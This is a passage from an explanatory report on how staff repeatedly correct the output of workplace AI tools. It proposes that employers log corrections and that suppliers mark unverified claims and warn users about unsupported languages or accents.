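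Repeated corrections are a useful sign that users are making up for a tool's faults rather than improving it. The pump maker's technicians had to work out the cause of a fault only once, because they then wrote a rule for it. A lawyer who removes the same American terms from every draft is correcting the output without improving the tool. None of the three studies followed people for long enough to show whether their corrections became less frequent. An employer could find out by asking staff to note for a fortnight what they correct and how long it takes. If the same fault keeps appearing, the employer could change the instructions or the supplier. Staff will keep honest notes only if they can admit to using AI without looking lazy.

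Suppliers could reduce some of the checking. Abdulhamid and colleagues suggest that a tool should mark each factual claim as traceable to a source or unverified, and warn users at the start if it cannot handle their language or accent. They have not tested either idea, but such a warning might have saved the outdoor company a month's subscription.
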